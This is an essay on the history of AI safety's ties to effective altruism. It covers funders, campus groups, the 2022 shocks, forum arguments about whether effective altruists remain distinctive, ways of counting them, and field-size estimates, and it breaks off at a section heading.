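# AI safety beyond effective altruism: how the field grew and whether effective altruists still add something distinctive

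## How AI safety grew out of effective altruism and began to separate from it

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. The movement supplied much of the early field's recruits and money, and some of the reasoning that led people to take up the work. Many of the people who now work on AI safety in government institutes, university groups and company teams have no tie to EA. How far the field has outgrown the movement and whether effective altruists still add something that others would not depend partly on what one counts.

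Effective altruists compare problems before choosing one to work on, and they give equal weight to people's interests wherever they live. Most of their effort has gone to global health, farmed animals, pandemics and AI. Some of them also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care especially about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and this concern is largely why the movement took up AI. If a technology could end or cripple civilisation and hardly anyone is working to prevent it, one more researcher may achieve more there than in a crowded field. This argument depends on the danger being large, the work being neglected and extra effort being helpful, and it has become harder to call the work neglected as the field has grown.

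The rationalist community, which aims at better reasoning, took up AI safety earlier. It formed between 2006 and 2009 around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on how to think. It overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct, since a person can want to reason well without being an altruist. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed up AI development. It turned to the dangers of AI some years later and eventually took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's relations with the young effective altruism movement improved under Luke Muehlhauser, its director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Muehlhauser later directed AI governance work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism.

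People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from a simple definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The choice of definition affects any count of effective altruists in the field. The simple definition includes someone who studies bias in hiring software. Other authors use the term only for technical work on misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, and so exclude that person. The effective altruist share of the field will probably look larger under the narrower definition.

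### The early field and its money

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They describe how these ideas spread through online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They don't cover parallel communities that work on AI's present-day harms, so we can't tell from their history how much of the wider field had other roots.

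Established AI researchers were involved in AI safety early. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought together Stuart Russell (co-author of the leading AI textbook), the presidents of two of the discipline's main bodies, Elon Musk, and staff from Google DeepMind and MIRI. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes rapid agreement that many challenges lay ahead, at a meeting its writer had expected to spend answering objections. A widely endorsed open letter followed. MIRI had an interest in reporting a consensus, but the guest list is evidence of early involvement even if the account overstates the agreement.

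Musk then put $10 million into a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of cost-effectiveness, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It named AI a priority cause in March 2015, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the reasoning. It seemed plausible that AI systems would match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks within the century, and such systems could have extremely good effects but also create risks from deliberate misuse or catastrophic accident. Open Philanthropy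 became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave considerably more from then on. That year it gave $5.5 million to help launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. A press article from the time, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that this was its biggest grant in the field so far. The Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute also funded the centre. Russell was a prominent computer scientist long before he received any of this money, and his case is an early example of why a researcher's convictions shouldn't be inferred from their funders.

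Much of the early money went to people and institutions because Open Philanthropy took the problem seriously before it knew what would help, as Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Its staff could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the danger or make it worse by favouring states with weaker safety standards. So it paid for academic research, new institutes and talent pipelines. Effective altruists call much of this "capacity-building", meaning courses, fellowships, student groups, events and career advice that bring people into a field and train them.

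The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which came out of effective altruism, has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. Programmes can recruit people to work on AI without needing them to accept the movement's other ideas, and some funders came to see this as an advantage. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, advised recruiters to put more emphasis on existential risk and less on effective altruism and longtermism.

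### Two shocks in November 2022

The crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had publicly tied his fortune to effective altruism and was one of its largest donors, so the collapse damaged the movement's reputation. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to the attention of people who had never heard of effective altruism. Because the two events were only nineteen days apart, it is hard to tell which of them caused a change that began that winter.

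ChatGPT's release widened the range of people who cared about AI safety. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments then gave higher priority to AI competition and access to advanced chips, and that agreement about the worst risks grew. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all came to say that preventing a catastrophe from AI should rank with preventing nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, turned their attention to safety. A student or civil servant could now learn about the problem from a newspaper, without any contact with effective altruists.

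The damage from FTX was uneven. 80,000 Hours had interim leadership for a prolonged period after the collapse, until it appointed Niel Bowerman as chief executive in January 2024. The general public seems to have noticed the scandal less. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, found in an early survey that only 20% of people who had heard of effective altruism had heard of FTX. Its later research, from February to April 2025, found that people familiar with effective altruism viewed it largely positively, much as in the previous year. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups, reports that result in *Building sustainable momentum*.

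### Campuses, career advice and a new name

At some universities, students could now choose between an effective altruism group and a group for AI safety alone. By mid-2023, organisers at MIT had advertised both kinds of programme with similar effort and received about five times as many applications for AI safety. Around two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions took part in the AI safety programme, along with students with significant research experience. Very few such students engaged with effective altruism. The organisers thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios. Graduate students and professors also came more readily to a group with a technical subject.

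These figures come from people who ran AI safety groups and wanted more funding for them, and they cover only a handful of very selective universities. There was also more continuity with effective altruism than the application counts suggest. Some organisers had previously run effective altruism groups, and they brought along reading lists and the habits of comparing options, putting the gravest risks first and changing plans when the evidence changes. A student at such a group could absorb much of effective altruism without hearing its name. By 2025, people in the effective altruism movement believed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist ones, although this was an impression rather than a count.

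On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy to put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gave the reasons: AGI by 2030 looked plausible, laws and norms were still unsettled, and few people were working to reduce the risks. The organisation would keep its older articles online and continue to list some jobs outside AI, but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and less community building for effective altruism. It pointed to CEA and other organisations that could carry on that work. On 1 April it also left Effective Ventures, the charity group that still housed CEA, and became legally separate.

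The organisation denied that its values had changed. It described them as "deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism" and listed prioritisation, impartiality, careful thought about whose interests count morally, open truth seeking, and scope sensitivity (giving more weight to larger problems, such as those that affect more individuals). It kept using effective altruist reasoning to decide what to do but spent less time bringing new people into effective altruism. Whether that counts as leaving the movement depends partly on definitions.

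Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The reasons it gave concern donors, though the timing might suggest that it wanted to escape an awkward association with effective altruism. It had worked mainly as the outsourced staff of Good Ventures and now wanted to work with many other donors. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders saw the funder as synonymous with Good Ventures and often confused it with better-known organisations, and that staff felt "Open" no longer described how they worked. Its mission, values and method of choosing causes stayed the same. It directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that amount in 2025 by November. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that this outside money went mostly to global health, and lists the effective altruism community among those previously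 funded by the couple behind Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving (2025) also claims to have "jumpstarted" AI safety starting in 2015. The claim is more accurate about the field's size than about its beginning, because MIRI had already been working on AI risks for years and Musk's $10 million programme was under way before Open Philanthropy contributed to it.

### The movement's own growth

Engagement with CEA's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024 but rose in 2025, so none of this means that effective altruism is dying. CEA sorts the people it reaches by how deeply they are involved, from those who read a few web pages to those in jobs it judges to have high impact.

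| Stage of involvement | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, from the rounded counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the ideas | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| Engaging repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Starting to act on the ideas | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| Making a significant contribution | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |

These figures count contacts with one organisation's programmes, and the same person can appear in more than one row. Part of the rise came from CEA running more events. It held nine EA Summits, its smaller introductory conferences, up from three, and attendance at them grew from 409 to 1,095. Attendance at its flagship EA Global conferences grew from 2,294 to 2,943. Introductory courses in a pilot programme at selected universities had 235 graduates, up from 113 the year before. The number of users logging in to the movement's online forum barely changed, from 11,318 in 2024 to 11,419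 in 2025. The last row is less reliable than the others because CEA lost its data source in November 2025 and extrapolated from earlier months. CEA's overall spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so a bigger budget does not by itself explain the growth. For 2026 it set a growth target of 10–15%, above its 2025 target of 7.5–10% but below the growth it achieved that year.

Measures outside CEA show a similar trend. In February 2026 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Will MacAskill, a philosopher and founding figure of effective altruism. According to Wiblin's summary, effective giving grew by about 40–50% over the previous year, to around $1.8 billion. More than 10,000 people had pledged a tenth of their income. MacAskill rejected the idea that effective altruism is a "legacy project" and proposed that it take on neglected problems of advanced AI beyond alignment.

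The number of effective altruists in AI safety can grow while their share of the field shrinks, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that people are leaving. For example, if their number rose by 20% in a year when the whole field grew by 50%, their share would fall by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8).

### Three questions and four measures

To ask whether effective altruists are still "distinctive" in AI safety is to ask at least three things:

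- What share of the people who work in the field are effective altruists?
- What share entered it through the movement, whatever they think of it now?
- Does the movement yield ideas that others would not have produced?

These three questions can have very different answers, so evidence on one does little to settle the other two. A movement might recruit half the people in a field without contributing anything original, or it might supply only one person in fifty but also the idea everyone else ends up working on.

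The share of effective altruists is itself hard to state, because people count them in different ways. Take an invented safety team of 20.

| Measure | Whom it counts | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Those who call themselves effective altruists | 3 | 15% |
| Route of entry | Those who came into the field through the movement | 7 | 35% |
| Shared values | Those who hold the movement's main values | 12 | 60% |
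| Source of pay | Those whose salary comes from a funder with roots in the movement | 16 | 80% |

One journalist could call this team 15% effective altruist and another 80%, and both figures would be arithmetically correct. The totals also limit how much the groups can overlap. At least nine of the 12 who share the movement's values do not call themselves effective altruists. People who share many of the movement's ideas or contacts without taking its name are often called EA-adjacent. At least four of the seven who entered through the movement do not use the name either, and at least four of the 16 who take the funder's money do not share the movement's values.

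Counting people by how they describe themselves is the simplest method and respects what they say, but the result changes with the label's reputation. If two of the three dropped the label after a scandal, the figure would fall from 15% to 5% even if nobody's beliefs or work changed. In a similar real case, a job candidate told CEA that she had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her résumé, and that she applied only after reading an April Fools' post that made fun of people who call themselves merely "adjacent".

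A researcher who prefers to identify effective altruists by shared values has to decide which values to ask about and how many a person must hold. The list from 80,000 Hours would serve as a questionnaire. This measure would include people who hold the values but hide the label. It would also include any doctor or economist who is impartial and sensitive to scope but has had no contact with the movement.

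How someone entered AI safety does not change if their views change later. But classifying people by route of entry requires a rule for mixed cases, such as someone who reads LessWrong at 17, studies machine learning for her own reasons, and then takes a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded. Even when the route is clear, it does not establish counterfactual influence, which is the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. Some of the seven might have entered AI safety anyway, and doing so became easier after ChatGPT.

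It is easy to trace who pays researchers, but this is a poor guide to what they believe. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy funded many grantees who disagreed about the nature of AI risk and how to reduce it, and that it counted this as a strength. It funded one group whose paper found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and another whose paper found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking at the time. If an AI company hired the whole invented team, the figure for source of pay would immediately drop from 80% to zero, while the other three figures would stay the same.

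How people describe themselves and what values they hold help show how many effective altruists work in the field, and how people entered the field helps show how many the movement brought in. Where their pay comes from is better evidence of financial dependence than of either number. None of these four measures shows whether the movement produces ideas that others would not. Suppose the team's best idea came from one of the eight people who do not share the movement's values, after a year of lunches with the 12 who do. Deciding whether to credit effective altruism would require finding out where the idea started, what its author had read and heard, and whether anyone outside the movement was close to the same idea.

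## The arguments for and against a distinctive role for effective altruists

The most detailed arguments about whether AI safety still needs effective altruism come from people who have worked for the movement's organisations and funders, and most appeared on the movement's own forum. These writers know both communities well, but their careers and friendships give them a stake in the answer, and they often rely on personal impressions. Setting out their arguments as premises and conclusions makes it easier to see which steps can be checked.

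### Whether recruits need the philosophy

Claire Zabel's advice to recruiters comes from a memo that she wrote in July 2022 (the date of June in some accounts is a mistake) and published eleven months later. At the time she led the Open Philanthropy team that worked on the growth of longtermist effective altruism. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, claimed that effective altruism and longtermism were no longer a "crux" for working on existential risk, meaning a belief on which the decision turns. Her argument runs roughly like this:

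1. If a catastrophe that could kill everyone may be near, almost anyone has a strong reason to help prevent it, because they and the people they love could die.
2. A newcomer can see that it may be near from the progress of AI and the warnings of credible experts, without learning any moral philosophy.
3. Effective altruism and longtermism put off some capable people who would respond to that message, because they find the ideas too utilitarian or too abstract.
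4. Therefore recruiters should talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism and longtermism.

Zabel tested this with a thought experiment in which everyone working on existential risk wakes up with no memory of how they came to the work, and then hears the arguments that the danger is close. She doubted they would choose to recruit others by first teaching them a demanding moral outlook. She suspected that effective altruists overrate this route because they took it themselves and because it brings in people whose company they enjoy.

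Some people already fit her description. Vanessa, who commented on the memo, had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, yet she was not a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. She mainly wanted to prevent it because everyone would otherwise die, including her and her children. She was also willing to recruit people who simply found the mathematics interesting. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* similarly argues that people don't need longtermism to be motivated to do most high-priority work.

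It is less clear how many such people there are. Zabel knew relatively few people working full-time on AI and biological risks who had been drawn in by the danger alone, and she called this the strongest counterargument she could think of. She found the share who had come through effective altruism surprisingly large, even given that recruiters had relied on it for years. She thought the objection had weakened by 2023.

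Another difficulty is that new recruits may agree with longtermists that AI is dangerous but disagree about which dangers deserve the most work. As Arepo, another commenter, pointed out, a message about saving your family applies to any disaster that would kill most people. Researchers on existential risk give much less attention to events that would kill 90% of humanity than to those that would cause extinction. Vanessa considered the death of 99.99% of people about as bad as extinction, whereas a longtermist would think it far less bad because the survivors could still have a long future.

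Recruits might also find it harder to change course. OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people that some charities are very effective, they might have taken much longer to notice AI. Jelle Donders added that an effective altruist will work on existential risk only as long as it seems the top priority, while a person who joined only for that cause has no similar reason to leave it. After Open Philanthropy renamed Zabel's team to refer to global catastrophic risks instead of longtermism, Barnes (2023) wrote in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that the change of emphasis might attract more resources but worsen the community's reasoning.

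Zabel's argument therefore works better as an account of how people can start in the field than as a claim that they will do the same work once they arrive. She proposed a "medium-sized" shift away from the movement's own recruiting for a few years, but did not want that recruiting to stop. By October 2025 she thought recruiters had gone too far, as she wrote in a reply to MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025).

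### A movement of its own, or no movement

If people can take up AI safety without effective altruism, the two might do better apart. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, drew AI safety as a circle that lay mostly inside effective altruism until about 2022 and had since grown partly out of it. He wanted AI safety to grow among machine-learning researchers, and effective altruism to grow through other causes and as a movement in its own right. His post and the comments on it suggest this argument:

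1. A cause with enough supporters and institutions of its own doesn't need to share a movement with other causes.
2. AI safety has reached that point or soon will.
3. Sharing a movement has costs for both, since AI safety misses people who have no interest in effective altruism, and AI crowds out the movement's other work.
4. Therefore the two should develop separate identities and institutions.

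David Nash gave an example of the downside for AI safety. At the 2023 EA Global conference in London, he met someone who had not realised that the event would cover AI safety until somebody suggested they attend after an AI safety fellowship. MacAskill had already written that AI safety was now big enough for a movement of its own. He was mainly concerned about effective altruism, which he wanted to stay open to several answers about how to do the most good. That openness would help if AI progress slowed, if the work stopped being neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong.

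Barnes hoped that effective altruism would come to have the same relation to AI safety as it has to global health, where effective altruists are a tiny minority. One commenter, lilly, roughly estimated that they spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide, or about 0.6%. A movement with a small share of a field can still believe that it contributes something unusual, such as a habit of comparing what different programmes achieve for the same money.

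The comparison has a weakness, because AI safety researchers can't count catastrophes avoided the way health programmes can often count deaths prevented. A field will find it harder to adopt a method of setting priorities when nobody can easily check the results. Barnes called his post rough speculation, and another commenter asked what his diagrams were based on besides intuition.

It is also unclear whether effective altruism would keep supplying something AI safety needs if the two separated. The philosopher Michael Plant compared the movement to a university, where people learn about their options and then leave. On this view, the movement would still matter to newcomers even if most AI safety workers eventually had nothing to do with it.

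MacAskill reports a more pessimistic attitude, which he associates with people at Constellation (a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley) and others deeply involved in AI safety. They regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that will fade, and they don't mind. The more generous version of their reasoning is that the movement gave people a way to search for the most important problems, and they found AI about ten years before most people saw its importance. On this view, AI has turned out to be the key issue of the time, so people can now stop searching and get on with the work.

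The trouble with this argument is that "AI" covers many problems, and someone who has chosen AI must still decide which of them to work on and how. A commenter called spra complained that many people compare causes until they arrive at AI safety and then stop comparing. The commenter's example was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept funding and staffing this work despite serious doubts about whether it would reduce existential risk. Whether or not those doubts are right, someone has to assess them, so people still have to set priorities after choosing AI.

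### Koehler's case that the movement is still needed

*Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) defends teaching effective altruist ideas and inviting people into the community, even for an organisation focused on AGI. Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, wrote it in a personal capacity. Besides technical work on misalignment, her goal includes preventing a small group from using AI to seize power and deciding how to treat AI systems that might have interests of their own.

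Her argument has three main premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which actions will make AGI go well, so people working on it must keep revising what they do.
2. AGI will raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, at a time when money, power and fashion pull people towards the wrong answers. People will therefore need to reason explicitly about what is right, and a community that rewards them for acting on it.
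3. Effective altruism helps people do both, and does so better than the existing alternatives.
4. Therefore it is worth promoting the movement's ideas and community for the sake of making AGI go well.

Koehler considers an objection to each premise. One is that some plans for AI have become more definite, so constant revision is less necessary. She accepts this for areas such as the governance of computer chips but notes that people only recently began to worry about AI-enabled seizures of power. She compares the whole effort to a start-up that is still testing products, rather than a factory that can simply hire more workers.

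People can also behave well without talking about morality, as many doctors and engineers do. Koehler replies that unspoken moral habits work best in familiar situations, where experience has shaped them. Nobody has experience of deciding whether an AI system should have rights. She also thinks it takes hard moral reasoning to decide whether an American victory in a race to AGI would be good for the world.

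Finally, Koehler agrees that a new movement devoted to AGI might suit the purpose better than effective altruism, but she expects that trying to build one would take a long time and probably fail. She then compares effective altruism with three existing communities. One is the School of Moral Ambition, a young organisation that the writer Rutger Bregman helped launch. It urges talented people to devote their careers to doing good.

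| Community | Helps people think through new problems | Explicitly moral | Morally innovative | Focused on making AGI go well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | At least somewhat | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less so, since they care more about reasoning than about doing good | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety outside those two | Doubtful | Doubtful, leaning towards no | No | Mainly on misalignment and misuse |
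| School of Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

Koehler bases the movement's rating for moral innovation on ideas such as longtermism, concern for the welfare of invertebrates, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. She belongs to the movement and warns that she doesn't know the other communities deeply, so her table is better treated as a list of hypotheses than as evidence. Effective altruism might well also have come out lower if the columns had covered technical skill, political breadth and ways of holding leaders to account.

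Some of Koehler's readers doubted the movement helps people resist pressure. David Manheim thought belonging to one community of friends had made people less able to argue about what to do or to oppose the AI companies. Holly Elmore went further and called effective altruist AI safety a "talent program" for Anthropic. If they are right, the community sometimes creates the kind of pressure Koehler hopes it will counteract.

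Noah Birnbaum made a different argument for the movement. AI safety can now bring prestige and influence, and may attract people who want those things. Someone who spent years as an effective altruist before entering the field, and was willing to switch causes, has given some evidence of better motives. He added that this evidence is imperfect. It would also weaken if being an effective altruist became a good way to get a desirable job in AI.

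Even if Koehler's first two premises are true, AI safety might need only more people with the qualities she describes, rather than the movement itself. Koehler acknowledges this, and says that trying to add those qualities to the AI safety community would be another reasonable strategy.

### MacAskill's case for problems that others have missed

MacAskill agrees that AI safety has its own institutions and momentum, and looks for effective altruism's role elsewhere. His essay describes three futures for the movement. It could fade away as a legacy movement, or return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He prefers the third, in which it makes the transition to a world with AGI a major part of its work while keeping its older causes.

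The new work would include the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers should give them, and their power to persuade people. It would also include the governance of space and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists might work mainly on causes outside the movement's usual ones for now, rising to 30% or more. His argument can be put in four steps:

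1. Together, these problems matter at least as much as technical alignment and the prevention of engineered pandemics.
2. Very few people are preparing to work on them.
3. They suit people with an effective altruist mindset, who are truth-seeking, sensitive to scope and quick to change their minds.
4. Therefore moving people into this work would be among the movement's biggest achievements, and generally worth more than adding people to technical safety.

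The claim about importance could still hold even if AI will probably seize control, after which little else would matter. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord showed this with simple arithmetic in the comments. Both assumed a 90% chance that misaligned AI takes over. Ord also assumed a 90% chance that humanity would waste most of the future's value even if it avoided a takeover, while MacAskill assumed an average loss of 50%.

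| | Ord's example | MacAskill's example |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures below measure | Chance of a near-best future | Expected value, as a share of the best outcome |
| With no further effort | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| After removing the takeover risk entirely | 1 × 0.1 = 10% | 1 × 0.5 = 50% |
| After halving both problems | 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% | 0.55 × 0.75 = 41.25% |

In Ord's example, halving both problems is better than removing one of them. In MacAskill's example, halving both is slightly worse, but he expects it to be easier. The arithmetic holds only if people can reduce the second problem in advance. RobertM, another commenter, doubted that they can, because he expects superintelligent AI to take control of the future from humans, for better or worse. He thought most of the listed problems would matter only if work on them helped to produce a friendly superintelligence.

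The claim about neglect is better supported, though not fully. Technical AI safety has training fellowships, and MacAskill estimates that starting salaries at some employers are around $1 million a year, including shares. He thinks there is almost no equivalent route into many of the other problems. Eli Rose, who funds field-building at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. This is one funder's experience, and potential applicants may not have known the money was available.

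Benjamin M. noted that AI ethicists with no tie to effective altruism had already been thinking about several of the problems on MacAskill's list, including the effects of AI on democracy. An effective altruist who counts only people in familiar fellowships could overlook these researchers and conclude that nobody is working on those problems. Benjamin M. agreed that the emphasis often differs, so the ethicists' work doesn't show that every problem on the list has enough people working on it.

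Recruits may not always help, either. A commenter called cb warned that the new areas have few mentors and little feedback, which makes it easy to steer a young field badly. cb added that the rare people with good judgement for such work would also be valuable in ordinary AI safety. MacAskill accepts that these areas can't yet absorb many people, and expects most of those interested to start in other careers and perhaps switch later. He compares the situation to work on AI takeover around 2014.

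Some people who work on these problems, or have thought about them at length, objected to the claim that the problems suit effective altruists. Raymond D, who studies gradual disempowerment, thinks that many effective altruists judge actions by their consequences for individuals, and can therefore miss how AI changes cultures and institutions. He would not press a button that doubled the number of people in all these areas if every newcomer leaned towards that way of thinking. Wei Dai, who does not call himself an effective altruist, thinks the movement attracts people who are too certain about one kind of altruism. MacAskill replied that effective altruists should not be the only hub, but that hardly anyone else was doing the work. The shortage of other people is a good reason for effective altruists to contribute, but it doesn't address the concern about what they would overlook.

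### Whether the useful habits belong to the movement

Koehler's and MacAskill's arguments both depend on the claim that effective altruists are unusually willing to revise their priorities. But their own accounts show that others share the habits involved. Koehler, for example, rates rationalists highly for flexible thinking and moral innovation. The full combination of flexible thinking, moral concern and attention to scale may be rarer, but neither she nor MacAskill measures how common it is inside and outside the movement.

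Some effective altruists in AI safety may not have these habits. Manheim wrote in 2023 that many of the "EA" AI safety people he knew were worried about a near-term threat, and did not compare causes impartially or care much about widening the circle of beings whose interests count. MacAskill himself says that very few people now try to work out which new areas deserve effort, because most are busy with the problems they already work on. David Moss likewise commented that the movement now does relatively little to compare causes. Effective altruism's tradition of revising its priorities is an advantage only if its members keep revising them.

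Whether AI safety groups could teach the same habits depends partly on how effective altruism produces them. An anonymous reader of Koehler's memo suggested that teaching the concepts does little by itself, and that the movement works mainly by attracting people who already like such ideas, connecting them, and letting newcomers learn quickly from that network. Another reader disagreed and thought that outreach often develops people's interest in these ideas. If the first reader is right, an AI safety course that borrowed effective altruism's reading list would not reproduce the movement's effects.

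In cb's last two years at university, the AI safety group seemed more serious and intellectually alive than the effective altruism group. Its members read more in their own time and were more willing to change careers. But cb said that the people who led the AI safety group had, at least initially, held effective altruist values or been involved in the movement. AI safety might foster these habits itself, or the group might have inherited them from its leaders. Later leaders with no such background would provide a better test.

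MacAskill wants AI safety groups to cover more of the problems he considers neglected, and effective altruism groups to continue beside them. He notes that BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, had already added AI-enabled coups to a reading list. Topics can evidently spread from effective altruism to AI safety groups, but it is harder to tell whether those groups also become willing to look for new ones.

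Matt Reardon, who has advised people for 80,000 Hours, argued in a 2026 forum post that a professional field tends to lose that willingness. As he describes it, employers in the field hire people for well-defined jobs and don't ask them to accept unusual ideas beyond the subject of the work. This lets them recruit people with very different views, and he considers the approach a worthwhile experiment. But employees who join this way may never work out for themselves why the job matters or whether something else matters more. Reardon wants a community that teaches people to form their own view of the world's problems, even if he disagrees with their conclusions.

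Replying to Reardon, lilly doubted that effective altruism is still such a community. She argued that its members can't keep trusting their methods more than their conclusions while treating AI safety as a settled conclusion. People who work on other causes then gain less from its conferences, and they are best placed to notice a mistake. Reardon answered that he would support thoughtful people whatever cause they chose. His plan addresses the objection only if funders and organisers are willing to support that range of work.

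### The problem of circular definition

MacAskill also argues, more directly, that even within AI safety, people with an effective altruist outlook tend to achieve far more. He says other people pressed this point on him. He also says many of the best examples are sensitive, so he instead quotes Caleb Parikh's comment on Koehler's memo. Parikh felt that almost all the "top-tier positive contributors" to shaping AGI had values typical of the movement. He listed 13 prominent people who had posted or commented on the movement's forum and whom he considered at least EA-adjacent.

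Parikh acknowledged that some of the 13 would not call themselves effective altruists, but thought this didn't matter, because he meant people who are sensitive to scope, impartial, altruistic and willing to take strange ideas seriously. The 13 include the rationalist Yudkowsky, whereas Koehler treats rationalists as an alternative to effective altruists. It is inconsistent to count rationalists as effective altruists when tallying successes and also treat them as a rival group that effective altruists outperform.

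The result also depends on what Parikh counts as top-tier work, as David T objected. Effective altruists will be common at research institutes that try to prevent AI from destroying humanity, because their movement encourages people to join such institutes. Their share will be much lower among the people with the most influence over how companies build AI, and probably very low among researchers on cultural bias or the effects of AI on jobs.

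If an observer counts anyone with good judgement about AI risk as an effective altruist, and counts as good only the work that such judgement favours, then effective altruists will do nearly all the good work by definition. Parikh's claim is not completely circular, because he admits that he mostly knows effective altruists and allows that some people who fit his definition have made AI more dangerous. But a convincing version would need to define "effective altruist" and "good work" before looking at the results. For example, a researcher could classify people by what they said about themselves five years earlier, then ask judges from outside the movement to rate their work without knowing how they were classified.

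### Four checkable predictions

Rose predicted, in reply to Koehler, that effective altruists start more new research programmes per head than other people in AI safety. Testing this requires defining "effective altruist" the same way for the founders and for the field. Suppose that effective altruists are 30% of the field and start 60% of its new programmes. Their rate is then 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, against 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 for everyone else, which makes them 3.5 times as productive by this measure. But if 60% of the founders and 60% of the field share the movement's values, the rates are equal. Counting the founders by their values and the field by self-description could therefore produce a large ratio even when there is no real difference.

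Effective altruists should also be more common in work that is useful but brings little pay or status. In the discussion of Koehler's memo, Ben West estimated that they made up less than 25% of the teams that handle misuse at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on. The projects he joined are not a random sample, and small projects often hire through friends, so the high share could reflect the movement's networks as much as its members' willingness to make sacrifices. Comparing the choices of people who had offers of both kinds of job would separate these explanations better.

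If Koehler and Reardon are right about professional fields, AI safety organisations with few effective altruists will seldom reconsider their priorities. One could test this by looking at how often they drop a line of research, begin a new one or change their view of the main danger after the evidence changes, and apply the same test to organisations run by effective altruists. Frequent changes would not be enough to show that a group responds to evidence, since it may be following its funders or the news.

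MacAskill's essay implies that problems outside standard AI safety will lack recruits unless effective altruists take them up. To test this, a researcher could record who works on several of the problems he lists, then check a few years later how many newcomers had any tie to the movement. The researcher would have to look in philosophy departments, law schools and AI ethics centres as well as the fellowships that effective altruists know. If AI welfare or the prevention of AI-enabled coups attracted many capable people from those places without the movement's money or encouragement, the prediction would be wrong.

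## Counts of people, organisations and money

Calculating effective altruists' share of the AI safety field requires knowing how many people work in it. Stephen McAleese's two detailed estimates are about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. His figures are good evidence that the field has grown a lot, but weaker evidence of how fast.

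### How McAleese counted

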